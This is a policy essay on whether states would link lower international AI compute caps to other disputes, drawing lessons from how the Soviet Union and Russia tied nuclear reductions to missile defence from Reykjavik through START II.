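# Would states tie AI compute cuts to other disputes? Lessons from the stalled nuclear reductions

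## Compute caps, deeper cuts and linkage

A compute cap is an agreed limit on the computation used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model, or on the computing hardware that a state or company may hold or run. No such cap is in force between states. Researchers and campaigners have drafted several, modeled on nuclear arms control, with a numerical limit, a method of counting, and inspectors to do the counting.

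Nuclear arms control also shows how deeper cuts can stall after states agree on an initial limit. New START, the 2010 treaty that limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, expired in February 2026, and the two countries had not agreed on a lower limit. Russia had refused to make deeper cuts unless the United States also dealt with missile defence and precision conventional weapons.

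A government might treat compute the same way. It could accept a first cap, then hold off on lowering it further until it got what it wanted on chip exports, supply chains, military AI or cyber operations. Diplomats call this linkage, which means making agreement on one issue depend on what happens on another. Linkage has a bad reputation among people who want arms agreements, but it only partly deserves it.

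### What a cap would count

Developers give a model its abilities through training, in which chips process large amounts of data and repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Inference means running the trained model, for example to answer a question or write code.

Governments can restrict compute more easily than data, algorithms or finished models, which are files and ideas that people can easily copy. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives the usual reasons for preferring compute. It is detectable, because large training runs need buildings full of hardware and a great deal of electricity. It is excludable, because governments can keep chips from a buyer through export controls, the rules that forbid or license the sale of goods, technology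 or computing services to foreigners. It is also quantifiable, because the number of operations is a rough proxy for what a model can do.

This argument depends mostly on the chips, whose supply chain relies on very few companies. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all the advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory used with them, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that this concentration makes it feasible to follow every new chip from the factory to the data centre.

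Total compute is the number of chips multiplied by their speed and the hours they run. Nvidia's H100, a common yardstick in these proposals, performs very roughly 10^15 operations a second in training arithmetic. Sixteen of them running at half that rate for a year perform about 2.5 × 10^23 operations. An operator that can account for its chip-hours can therefore show that too few remain for a forbidden run. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call this compute accounting. They write that most of the verification methods they survey need years of research first, although on-site inspectors can often substitute for missing technology.

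A compute cap can limit either hardware or training runs. A limit on training runs forbids a particular use of chips, so an owner could keep a hundred thousand of them and use them all for inference, as long as no single model takes more than the agreed number of operations to train. Inspectors then have to establish what the chips are doing as well as where they are. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start counting declared chips at once if states let them in. They think it would be much harder to prove that those chips are taking no part in a large training run, because a determined state can disguise the work or spread it over many small sites.

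A limit on hardware forbids capacity above some level, whatever its owner does with it. It is simpler to check than a limit on training, but it costs more because it also cuts into inference, which paying customers use. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train and only a few to run. A hardware limit tight enough to control inference would therefore restrict much ordinary commercial computing. A limit on training, however, does nothing about a dangerous model that has already been trained.

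The published proposals mix the two. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight of them and found numerical thresholds in four. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets the lowest threshold for a ban. The other three, all from 2025, are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre. The figures for these three come from Koopmanschap and Barten's table.

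| Proposal | Ban on training runs above | Licensing or monitoring of runs above | Ban on hardware above | Licensing or monitoring of hardware above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | – | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | – | – | – |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP per second | 10^17 FLOP per second |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP per second | 10^18 FLOP per second |

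The bans differ by a factor of a thousand. The hardware ceilings limit how quickly a run could reach them. At 10^19 operations a second, a run of 10^27 operations would take more than three years, and at 10^20 it would take about four months. The sixteen-chip threshold in the first row works similarly. An unmonitored cluster of that size, running at half speed, would pass 10^22 operations in about two weeks but would need four years to reach the outright ban.

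Two legal instruments have set compute thresholds without capping compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and requires its developer to assess risks and report serious incidents. A US executive order of 2023 required developers to report large training runs, until the White House revoked it in January 2025. Both relied on figures supplied by the companies. In April 2026, Ansari placed proposals for agreements between states at the "conceptual or early negotiation stage", and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their own proposal does not yet exist. Any statement about how governments would bargain over a second, lower cap is therefore an inference from the engineering and from other treaties.

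### Why lowering a cap is a different bargain

In 2025, a ban on training above 10^27 FLOP would have affected only developers at the frontier or about to reach it. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, by the estimate that Scher and colleagues use, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. Both are at least 200 times below the ban. A cap that high would barely constrain other developers, and would even appeal to them because it stops the leader from pulling further ahead, so the leader is the one that needs persuading.

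At 10^24, the ban would have stopped both models. Every major developer in both countries now gives something up, and so do third countries that had little reason to care about the higher limit. A government that signed the first cap because it gave up nothing by doing so now has its first real reason to ask for something in return.

A lower limit also makes any advantage it doesn't cover more valuable. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well on roughly a fifth of the training compute, according to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). That efficiency gap is one advantage among several while both companies can use as much compute as they like, but under a tight common cap it could be most of the difference between them. Inference chips, models that a state trained before the cut, and classified programmes would also matter more. Barnett expects that states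 which see a ban coming might stockpile hardware and may refuse to open military data centres to rival inspectors. Missile defence is a nuclear parallel, since a few dozen interceptors matter little against thousands of warheads but a good deal more against a few hundred.

A lower compute limit also makes cheating more rewarding. If a state hides 10,000 H100s and runs them at half speed, it would need over six years to complete a training run that breaks a 10^27 FLOP limit, so the chips are nearly useless for cheating, but it could break a 10^24 FLOP limit in less than three days.

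Detection begins to fail at about 10,000 chips. A facility of that size draws some 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that satellites can see, whereas one with a hundred chips fits into a 12-metre container with no tell-tale equipment outside. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if the owner works to conceal them. They estimate that of some 20 million AI chips in the world, on the order of a million may be impossible to trace to an owner. They note that their 10,000 figure rests on a single study from open sources, and intelligence agencies may well do better. Still, a state that is asked to go below that size has a genuine reason to ask for more inspection, or some control over the chip supply, in return.

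A fixed compute cap also loosens over time, a problem with no close counterpart in warheads, where a limit could stay unchanged for ten years and mean much the same. As algorithms improve, developers need less compute to reach a given level of ability. Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate of a threefold fall each year; Barnett reports estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. An unchanged cap therefore permits stronger models every year. To hold ability constant, a limit of 10^27 would have to fall to 10^24 in a little over six years at the threefold rate, or in about twenty months at the sixtyfold rate. Restrictions on research might slow this, but otherwise the parties would repeatedly have to consider lowering the cap, and each time a state could attach a new condition.

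In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a pause in which two rivals stop improving their AI systems while their hardware stock keeps growing. If the follower secretly resumes, the leader has limited time to notice and respond, and that time shrinks as hardware grows. In the worked example, the follower starts six months behind. It would need 12 months to catch a halted leader if it resumed at the outset, but only 5.74 months after two years of pause. If the follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind, the initial 12 months falls to 4.4. Cooperation lasts until month 18.9 in the main example, or until month 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much.

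These results come from an illustrative scenario with assumed payoffs, and the model describes a freeze rather than a falling cap. But the same mechanism should apply to a falling cap. Cutting permitted training while leaving hardware alone doesn't lengthen the warning time, and two equally strong states have less warning time than a leader and a laggard. A government that thought this through would probably want the negotiations to cover hardware, and hence chip supply, before it agreed to a lower cap.

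Some things about a second cut are easier, because by then inspectors have been working for some years and each side knows how the other behaves under the rules. Scher and colleagues propose building up in stages partly for this reason, and observe that arms control has usually grown that way. Engineering cannot settle whether this familiarity outweighs the added difficulty of a lower cap.

### Linkage in practice and in theory

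The word "linkage" entered diplomatic talk with Richard Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger. On 4 February 1969, two weeks into his presidency, Nixon wrote to the secretaries of defence and state about the strategic arms talks that Moscow wanted. In the letter, printed in *Foreign Relations, 1969-1976, Volume I, Foundations of Foreign Policy*, he said he did not want "artificial linkages" between particular elements of different disputes. But he also wrote that the decision on when to begin the talks should take account of progress in the Middle East and in the Paris talks on Vietnam, and that Washington should keep open, at least in public, the option of holding no arms talks at all. The Johnson administration had tried to keep agreements of mutual interest separate from disputes elsewhere. Nixon thought this let the Soviets use arms talks as a safety valve while they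 made trouble elsewhere.

Kissinger presented the policy to reporters two days later as a middle course. He said that people in the 1950s had believed political settlement must come before disarmament, while a later school of arms controllers had treated the arms race as a separate problem. Nixon, he said, wanted only enough political movement to show good faith. How much was enough stayed vague, perhaps on purpose. Nixon told congressional leaders on 19 February that progress on one front was not "a condition" of progress on the other. He told Charles de Gaulle much the same nine days later, while also opposing an arms agreement without political progress. The Soviets had trouble interpreting this. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on a February meeting with the Soviet ambassador quotes Malcolm Toon, the US official who drafted the meeting's record, as saying the Soviets were "uneasy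 as to the real meaning of linkage". The talks opened that November, with neither Vietnam nor the Middle East settled.

The same administration also practised another kind of linkage within the talks, between offensive and defensive weapons. The two 1972 agreements known as SALT I froze certain offensive missile forces and restricted anti-ballistic missile systems. *Nixon and Arms Control* describes them as the end of a three-year effort to tie offence to defence. Offence and defence were connected whatever either side's bargaining position, because a defensive system changes how many missiles get through, and therefore what a limit on missiles is worth.

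Linkage is substantive when the issues actually affect each other, as missile defence affects the value of a nuclear arsenal, and tactical when one side ties unrelated issues together for leverage. Nixon's linking of Okinawa's return to limits on Japanese textile exports was a fairly pure tactical case. A workable test is whether the second issue would change the value of the first even if nobody were negotiating. Soviet arms for North Vietnam did not change what an American missile could do, so by that test linking arms control to Vietnam was tactical. Governments seldom describe their own linkages that way, and Nixon would have disputed the label on the ground that wars come from political quarrels more often than from weapons.

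Scholars took up the subject a decade later. Stein (1980), in *The Politics of Linkage*, defines linkage as a state's making its conduct on one issue contingent on another state's behaviour in a different area, and uses simple two-player games to distinguish coerced, threat-induced and mutual linkage. Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, saw most of the famous cases as attempts by a strong party to extend its power from one field to another. They added a second motive from the economics of exchange, which is that two governments that care about different things can both gain by trading across issues.

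Haas (1980), in *Why Collaborate?*, was more interested in how issues come to seem connected. He argued that new knowledge and new aims lead governments to change which issues they negotiate together. This matters for AI, where the facts are still changing. Officials may change their minds in good faith about whether a training cap and a cyber programme belong in the same negotiation, because the answer depends on what a model of a given size turns out to be able to do.

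Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, explains that adding an issue can create or widen the range of deals that both sides prefer to no deal. It can also give one-sided gains to the stronger party, or shrink that range to nothing. *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation* treats the threat of lost cooperation as a resource. If two states value one agreement so much that neither would break it, the fear of losing it can sustain a weaker agreement tied to it. The benefit grows when the two issues are substitutes, because losing both at once then hurts more than the separate losses added together, and shrinks when they are complements. Carraro and Marchiori (2004), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, find that in negotiations among many countries, tying a common good to an economic deal may bring more cooperators to the first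 but drive some away from the second.

### A worked example

Suppose two states, A and B, already have a compute cap and are discussing a lower one. Each government compares an outcome only with having no deal, which it scores as zero, so a point on A's scale need not equal a point on B's. A fears B's next models and values the cut at +3, while B values it at −1. B wants relief from A's export controls on chips, which would be worth +3 to B and −1 to A.

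| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute cut alone | +3 | −1 |
| Export relief alone | −1 | +3 |
| Cut and relief together | +2 | +2 |
| Extra demand alone | −3 | +1 |
| All three together | −1 | +3 |

B refuses the cut by itself and A refuses the relief by itself, so a well-meaning official who kept the two negotiations strictly separate would get neither. Linking them in one package makes a deal possible, and both sides gain 2. A package here is a set of commitments that either all hold or all lapse, or that follow a fixed order.

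Now suppose B also demands that A give up a military AI programme, and that A would lose 3 points by doing so while B would gain 1. With all three items in the package, A ends at −1 and rejects it, so B loses the 2 points it would have had without the demand. The package fails because the demand is too large. If A had lost only 1 point from it, A would have ended at +1 and signed reluctantly, which is the one-sided gain that Sebenius describes. B may have misjudged how much A would accept, or domestic pressure may have kept B from dropping the demand. B may also never have wanted the compute cut and used the demand as a respectable way to prevent it.

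These sums assume that each measure's value does not depend on the others, but under substantive linkage it does. Suppose B makes the version of the demand that lowers A's total by only 1. This time, B loses 1 from the compute cut if A limits its military AI and 4 if A does not, because an unlimited programme becomes more dangerous to B once B's own training shrinks. Without the military limit, B loses 4 and gains 3, a net of −1, so it refuses. With the limit, A ends at +1, and B loses 1 and gains 3 and 1, a net of +3. Dropping the demand now wrecks the agreement, whereas in the table only dropping it could save the agreement, even though B's negotiators might use exactly the same words in both situations.

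A stated condition is thus weak evidence of what would happen if the other side met it or ignored it. Understanding any linkage, whether over warheads, battleships or chips, requires knowing who tied which issues together, whether those issues were connected in fact or only in the bargaining, and what later loosened or hardened the tie, such as a technical finding, a new leader, a concession elsewhere or the passage of time. Nixon's assurances of February 1969 would be a poor guide to these questions without the private letter that came before them and the date the arms talks actually began.

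## How Moscow untied nuclear treaties from the Strategic Defense Initiative, 1986–1991

The 1972 agreements tied limits on offensive weapons to limits on missile defence, but only the defensive limits had no expiry date. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty banned a nationwide missile defence. According to the State Department's outline, it allowed each country two sites with at most 100 interceptors each, one to protect its capital and one to protect a field of intercontinental missiles. The agreement on offensive weapons was only a five-year freeze at existing levels. Aerospace Corporation (2021) describes that freeze as a holding action, meant to complement the ABM Treaty and give the two sides time to negotiate a fuller agreement.

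The United States had therefore accepted a permanent limit on defences in return for a temporary one on Soviet missiles, and it wanted a way out if the fuller agreement never came. On 9 May 1972 its chief negotiator, Gerard Smith, formally stated that if the two countries did not agree on more complete offensive limits within five years, US supreme interests could be in jeopardy, and that this would be a basis for leaving the ABM Treaty (Federation of American Scientists, *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements*, 1972). Washington thus linked limits on defences to limits on offensive weapons before Moscow did. The five years passed without such an agreement, but the United States stayed in the treaty until 2002.

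### The Soviet condition

In March 1983 Ronald Reagan announced a research programme on defences against ballistic missiles, some of them in space. It was later named the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), though most people called it Star Wars. Soviet leaders saw it as an attempt to take away their ability to retaliate. An imperfect defence would do little against a full Soviet attack, but it might stop the few missiles that survived an American first strike. Podvig notes in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* that US intelligence applied much the same reasoning to Soviet defences. Moscow therefore had a substantive reason to link nuclear treaties to SDI.

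When the two governments agreed in late 1984 to resume arms talks, Moscow at first wanted a ban on space weapons before it would discuss offensive cuts. It settled for parallel talks but still refused any reductions without limits on defences. Soviet officials considered finishing an offensive treaty and then postponing its implementation until the space talks succeeded. Nazarkin (2021), who negotiated for the Soviet side, recalls that Moscow offered to cut offensive arms if both countries promised to stay in the ABM Treaty for 15 to 20 years. At Reykjavik it reduced the period to ten years.

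### Reykjavik, October 1986

Washington expected little from the meeting in Iceland. In its briefing book, the State Department assumed that the best result would be a warhead ceiling between the American figure of 5,500 and the Soviet figure of 6,400, according to *The Reykjavik File*, a collection of declassified records from both countries (Savranskaya and Blanton 2006). But the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had told his staff to prepare a breakthrough, with the elimination of nuclear weapons as the final aim. He arrived with an offer to halve strategic arms and remove intermediate-range missiles from Europe, in a single package that also covered the ABM Treaty.

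By the last session, on the afternoon of 12 October, the two sides were exchanging drafts of a single paragraph. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) gives the Soviet text and the final American one.

| | Soviet text | Final US text |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the ABM Treaty | Neither side for ten years | Neither side for ten years |
| Cuts by the end of 1991 | Half of strategic offensive arms | Half of strategic offensive arms |
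| Cuts by the end of 1996 | All remaining strategic offensive arms | All remaining offensive ballistic missiles |
| Testing of defences | No testing of space components outside laboratories | Whatever the ABM Treaty permits |
| After ten years | Negotiate a solution acceptable to both | Either side may deploy defences, unless they agree otherwise |

Reagan and Gorbachev nearly settled their difference over which weapons to eliminate. Gorbachev objected that the American text left out bombers, and after some confusion Reagan said it would be fine with him to eliminate all nuclear weapons. Gorbachev said they could do that, and George Shultz, the US secretary of state, said, "Let's do it."

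Gorbachev then turned to the testing of defences and said he could not do without the word "laboratory". Reagan replied that research starts in a laboratory but eventually has to go outdoors, and that the two countries had always read the ABM Treaty differently on this point. Since 1985 his administration had argued that the treaty, read broadly, allowed tests of new kinds of defence in space. Earlier in the session Reagan had suggested leaving the question of permitted testing to a later summit in Washington, but Gorbachev answered that there was no package unless they settled it.

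Reagan and Gorbachev both gave domestic politics as one reason for refusing. Reagan had promised Americans that he would not give up SDI, and his right-wing critics were already attacking him. Gorbachev said people in Moscow would call him a fool if he agreed to deep cuts while American tests went ahead in space. When Reagan asked him to concede the point as a personal favour, Gorbachev replied that he would have understood a request to buy grain from American farmers, but this was a matter of principle. Reagan stood up, and the meeting ended without an agreement.

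Reagan's account of the failure, in the Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, is that the Soviets had tied every nuclear issue into one package to kill SDI. But Podvig finds no sign in the Soviet documents that Moscow ever considered trading its missiles for limits on SDI. He thinks Soviet leaders wanted the reductions for their own sake, saw SDI as an obstacle to them, and were prepared to wait until Washington reconsidered. Podvig's reading fits the later history of the strategic treaty better, because a government that mainly wanted to kill SDI would hardly have given up its best leverage. However, Reagan was partly right about the intermediate-range missiles.

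The Soviet position on testing began to shift almost at once. On 30 October the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, discussed allowing tests in the air and at ground sites, though still not in space. Savranskaya and Blanton conclude that Gorbachev had by then largely accepted Reagan's formula, but too late, because the Iran-Contra scandal was about to cripple the White House. That seems to overstate how far he had moved, since tests in space were a large part of what Reagan had refused to give up. Shultz would not discuss the new proposals when he met the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, that November.

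### Separating the intermediate-range missiles

The first treaty Moscow separated from the Strategic Defense Initiative covered intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF), chiefly the Soviet SS-20 and the American Pershing II and cruise missiles in Europe. The Politburo made this decision on 26 February 1987, and the National Security Archive's *On Soviet-American Relations and Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Armaments* (1987) contains notes of the discussion. Andrei Gromyko, the former foreign minister, suggested taking the SS-20s out of the negotiating package, although he called this a step backwards. Yegor Ligachev, a senior party secretary, argued that cutting the missiles at once would win over public opinion without weakening Soviet defences.

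Gorbachev was undecided at first. When Ligachev asked what Moscow would lose, he answered, "We need SS-20s to delay the deployment of SDI." But he dismissed the defence minister's reminder about British and French missiles, saying there would be no war with either country. He wondered aloud whether Moscow could trade the medium-range missiles for an agreement on Afghanistan, but Anatoly Dobrynin, the former ambassador in Washington, told him it would not work. In the end, Gorbachev told his colleagues to "untie the package", partly to make up for the bad impression left by the Soviet return to nuclear testing. He had suggested announcing the decision in mid-March but did so two days after the discussion.

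These notes suggest that Moscow tied INF to SDI mostly as a tactic. An American shield against intercontinental missiles would have done little to change the value of an SS-20 aimed at West Germany, and Gorbachev's remark about delaying SDI sounds like an attempt to use the tie as leverage. That probably helps explain why Moscow dropped this tie first, more than two years before it formally untied the strategic treaty from SDI.

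Gorbachev still had to overcome resistance from the military. Savranskaya and Blanton write in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* that Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, had accepted the removal of intermediate-range missiles at Reykjavik only as part of the full package. In April 1987 Gorbachev and Shevardnadze went further and agreed, in a meeting with Shultz, to include the Oka, a new missile that the Soviet military had tested only to 400 kilometres, below the treaty's 500-kilometre threshold. They kept Akhromeyev out of that part of the meeting. A month later a West German amateur pilot landed a light aircraft beside Red Square, which gave Gorbachev a reason to replace the defence minister, who openly opposed the concession. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty on 8 December 1987.

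### START and the 1991 statements

The larger negotiation was over the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which was meant to cut long-range nuclear forces by about half. Podvig writes that the Soviet side effectively dropped the missile defence issue at the Washington summit of 1987. But Moscow formally kept the condition until September 1989, when Shevardnadze met James Baker, the new secretary of state, in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Remove Major Obstacle to Arms Treaty* reported that Moscow would no longer make the treaty depend on limits to American missile defence work.

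By the next day the two delegations appeared to disagree about what the concession meant. The Los Angeles Times' *Disagreement Seen on Soviet Concession* reported that Shevardnadze confirmed the two sides could complete START without a parallel agreement on defences, but insisted that Moscow could withdraw from the treaty if the United States violated the ABM Treaty. The joint statement described the concession without this condition. The Los Angeles Times' *Talks Aim for Pre-Summit Arms Accord* took the omission as a sign that the condition was only there to save face. But Nguyen (1989), in *A Potential Soviet Compromise on Ballistic Missile Defense*, noted that some people had discounted the whole change because Moscow kept the right to withdraw.

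Almost nothing of the tie remained in the treaty itself. Burt's *Memorandum From the Head of the Delegation* described to Baker a proposed settlement in which the preamble would mention Article XI of the ABM Treaty, which only commits the parties to keep negotiating on offensive arms. In return for this and several other points, the United States would accept a ban on using START missiles to put weapons in space, which Burt called "our major concession". The preamble of the signed treaty, reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Reduction and Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1991), includes the reference to Article XI.

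The Soviet Union put its real position in a separate statement, which its deputy foreign minister, Aleksei Obukhov, exchanged with the US ambassador, Linton Brooks, on 13 June 1991. Both sides' texts are in the Federation of American Scientists' *Joint Statements* (1991). Moscow declared that START could be "effective and viable" only if the parties complied with the ABM Treaty as signed in 1972. START, like most arms treaties, allowed a party to withdraw if extraordinary events jeopardised its supreme interests. Moscow said such events included either party's withdrawal from the ABM Treaty or material breach of it.

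The American statement conceded that the United States could not limit the Soviet right to withdraw from START, but called the idea that leaving the ABM Treaty could justify withdrawal "without legal or military foundation". Nineteen years earlier, Smith had argued for a similar link between treaties, saying that failure to agree on more complete limits on offensive weapons could justify an American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty.

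### Why Moscow changed its mind

Podvig, who worked from the papers of the Soviet defence-industry official Vitalii Kataev, finds no evidence that SDI added much to the Soviet Union's economic burden. This weakens the best-known explanation for Soviet concessions, which is that the country could not afford a technological race with SDI. The Soviet response of July 1985 looked enormous, but it consisted mostly of older projects under two new names, and many of the others never got past the planning stage. Gorbachev certainly wanted relief from military spending, and his aide Anatoly Chernyaev wrote in January 1986 that the country could not revive until it was free of the arms race. But the documents show little discussion of moving resources to the civilian economy until about 1988.

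Kataev's files are limited evidence because they come from the part of the state that profited from military programmes, which was less likely to record doubts about their cost. The General Staff's archives remain closed. Still, the economic argument has a more basic weakness. It explains why Gorbachev wanted cuts, but not why he stopped tying them to SDI, since he also wanted cuts at Reykjavik, where he turned down the biggest ones on offer because of SDI. The idea that Washington planned the outcome doesn't explain the change either. Reagan's former national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, reportedly called SDI "the greatest sting operation in history", but the programme's first chief scientist says in the Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye* that there was neither a sting nor a plan.

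Scientific advice may explain the change better, though the timing doesn't fit well. Soon after Reagan's speech, a Soviet commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov concluded that prototypes of laser and other beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. Gorbachev's scientists had also told him before Reykjavik that decoys and extra warheads could defeat a defence cheaply, but he still insisted there that SDI testing be confined to the laboratory. In their later work, Savranskaya and Blanton say that his fear of SDI had faded by early 1987, partly because of Velikhov and his colleague Roald Sagdeev, but perhaps more because two summits had built some trust. Yet in the February Politburo meeting he was still discussing how to delay SDI's deployment.

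After Reykjavik, the advice on countering SDI became a plan. Two days after the summit, the Politburo asked the military and the defence industry for specific countermeasures, and the Defence Council received their proposals in July 1987. These included missiles that burned out sooner or rotated in flight to spread the heat of a laser, and simple weapons for attacking the satellites on which SDI would depend. One design gave the heavy SS-18 missile eight separate second stages, so that a defence would face many targets early in the flight. Most of the proposals used proven technology and cost relatively little. Podvig argues that the plans gave Soviet leaders the confidence to go on with reductions, even though they carried out none of the missile measures. This argument explains START well but cannot fully explain the INF decision, which came five months before the plans were ready.

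Political reasons are more prominent in the internal record on INF. Alexander Yakovlev, a close adviser, argued in a memorandum of 25 February 1987 that if Gorbachev wanted a strategic treaty while Reagan was in office, he had to sign a separate INF treaty as soon as possible. The historian Frances FitzGerald instead gives much of the credit to Andrei Sakharov, the physicist and dissident, who had just returned from internal exile and publicly urged Gorbachev to stop letting SDI hold up everything else. Savranskaya and Blanton reply that the credit belongs to other people, based on Gorbachev's documents. They probably have the better case, because Yakovlev's memorandum reached Gorbachev the day before the Politburo met, though Sakharov may have made the idea easier to defend.

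The US Congress also made SDI less frightening to Moscow. It repeatedly gave the programme less money than Reagan requested, and in late 1987 it barred spending on tests that went beyond the traditional reading of the ABM Treaty. Congress had in effect imposed part of the limit that Gorbachev failed to get at Reykjavik. This must have made it easier for Moscow to drop the START condition in 1989, but the February 1987 notes don't record anyone mentioning Congress, and the testing restriction did not yet exist then.

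Moscow's demand for limits on missile defences also affected its own weapons programme. The Soviet defence industry was building a space laser called Skif and planned to launch a test craft in 1987 with targets and a tracking system on board. These plans became embarrassing after Reykjavik, and officials cancelled the experiments in February 1987. The craft failed to reach orbit that May, and work on its successor had stopped by September. Podvig suggests that Soviet leaders had wanted limits on defences partly because they doubted that they could restrain their own industry. Once they had begun to restrain it, they needed the American concession less.

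All of these reasons depended to some extent on the ABM Treaty remaining in force. While it did, the United States could not legally deploy a nationwide defence, and Soviet planners could hold off on their countermeasures, which they had designed in case the two sides failed to agree on offensive reductions or the United States withdrew from the treaty. American withdrawal was also one of the events that Moscow named in June 1991.

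### From a precondition to a right of withdrawal

Moscow never gave up the claim that offence and defence belonged together, but it changed when the claim would take effect. At Reykjavik, Gorbachev would not sign unless Reagan accepted the word "laboratory". Reagan refused, and both countries lost cuts that they wanted. Under the 1991 version, the cuts could begin first, and the condition would matter only if the ABM Treaty later broke down. Washington could tell Moscow that its interpretation was wrong and still sign START, because neither government had to settle the disagreement unless the ABM Treaty broke down.

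The event was also narrower than the original demand. SDI research alone would not count, but withdrawal from the ABM Treaty or a material breach of it would. A party leaving the treaty had to give six months' notice, and a large defence would take years to build, so the Soviet Union could expect considerable warning. A compute treaty would need a trigger about as easy to see.

Soviet negotiators took the same approach to another dispute. The United States was selling Trident missiles to Britain, and Moscow worried that the sales could get around the START limits. It stated that it would consider itself entitled to withdraw if Washington changed the existing arrangement so as to circumvent the treaty and alter the strategic balance, but it did not make an end to the sales a condition of signing.

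A reserved right to withdraw gives weaker protection than a precondition. It doesn't oblige the other side to do anything, and a state may already have destroyed many of its weapons by the time it has grounds to leave. Leaving would also free the other side from its limits. The United States had faced a similar choice when Smith's five years ran out, and had chosen to keep the ABM Treaty.

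## Missile defence and the end of further nuclear cuts, 1993–2026

The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in June 2002. Moscow had declared in 1991 that such a withdrawal would entitle it to leave START, but Russia stayed in, and the treaty ran until December 2009. Russia instead gave up START II, a later treaty that had never taken effect. It later signed New START while recording its objection to missile defence, and has not agreed to a lower limit since.

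### START II and the end of the ABM Treaty

George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin signed START II on 3 January 1993. It would have cut each country to between 3,000 and 3,500 deployed strategic warheads and banned land-based intercontinental missiles with more than one warhead. These missiles made up most of Russia's force, while the United States relied mainly on submarines. Semenov (2021) writes in *Strategic Offensive Arms Control in Russia-U.S. Relations* that carrying out the treaty might have weakened Russia's ability to retaliate.

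Missile defences would have made this worse. A ten-warhead missile that survives a first strike can give a defence ten targets, while a single-warhead missile gives it one. Some members of the Duma, the lower house of the Russian parliament, argued that American defences would undermine Russia's deterrent, particularly once Russia had eliminated its multiple-warhead missiles, according to the US Congressional Research Service.

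The US Senate approved START II in 1996, but the Duma delayed its vote. To win the Duma's support, the two governments agreed in 1997 to move the deadline for dismantling weapons from 2003 to the end of 2007. They also distinguished defences against shorter-range missiles, which the ABM Treaty allowed, from defences against strategic missiles, which it restricted. The Duma still kept postponing the vote, and the Arms Control Association notes that two postponements followed the start of US air strikes, against Iraq in December 1998 and Yugoslavia in March 1999. Some members also objected to NATO's expansion, so missile defence was only one of several disputes that held up the treaty.

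The Duma finally approved START II on 14 April 2000, by 288 votes to 131, but attached conditions. The Arms Control Association's *START II Resolution of Ratification* sets them out. Article 2 of the ratification law followed the 1991 approach and let Russia withdraw if the United States violated or left the ABM Treaty. Article 9 returned to using a precondition, under which START II would not enter into force until the United States had ratified both the new deadline and the 1997 agreements on missile defence.

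Ratification required two-thirds of the US Senate, where opponents of the ABM Treaty had vowed to defeat the agreements (Carnegie Endowment, 2000). On 26 April Jesse Helms, the Republican chair of the Foreign Relations Committee, announced that his committee would consider no arms agreement with Russia before the November elections. According to the Acronym Institute, Helms feared that President Clinton was desperate for a breakthrough and would settle for inadequate changes to the ABM Treaty. The Duma had in effect let American senators who wanted to end the ABM Treaty decide the fate of START II, and those senators could block both START II and the agreements by doing nothing.

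George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal from the ABM Treaty in December 2001, and the withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002. Bush said that day that the task was now to deploy defences against "limited missile attacks" (Acronym Institute, *US Withdrawal from ABM Treaty/Russia Withdrawal from START II, June 13/14*, 2002). The next day, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II. Russian Foreign Ministry officials told Bellona (2002), a Norwegian environmental group, that Washington had failed to ratify START II fully and had invalidated the ABM Treaty.

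The evidence that the missile defence dispute wrecked START II is weaker than the dates suggest. Boese (2002), in *Russia Declares Itself No Longer Bound by START II*, calls the announcement more symbolic than substantive. Three weeks earlier, Bush and Vladimir Putin had signed the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty, which would limit each country to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed warheads by 2012. Russia therefore accepted a lower limit than START II's after Washington had announced it was leaving the ABM Treaty. Semenov points out that the new treaty, unlike the other agreements on strategic arms, did not mention missile defence.

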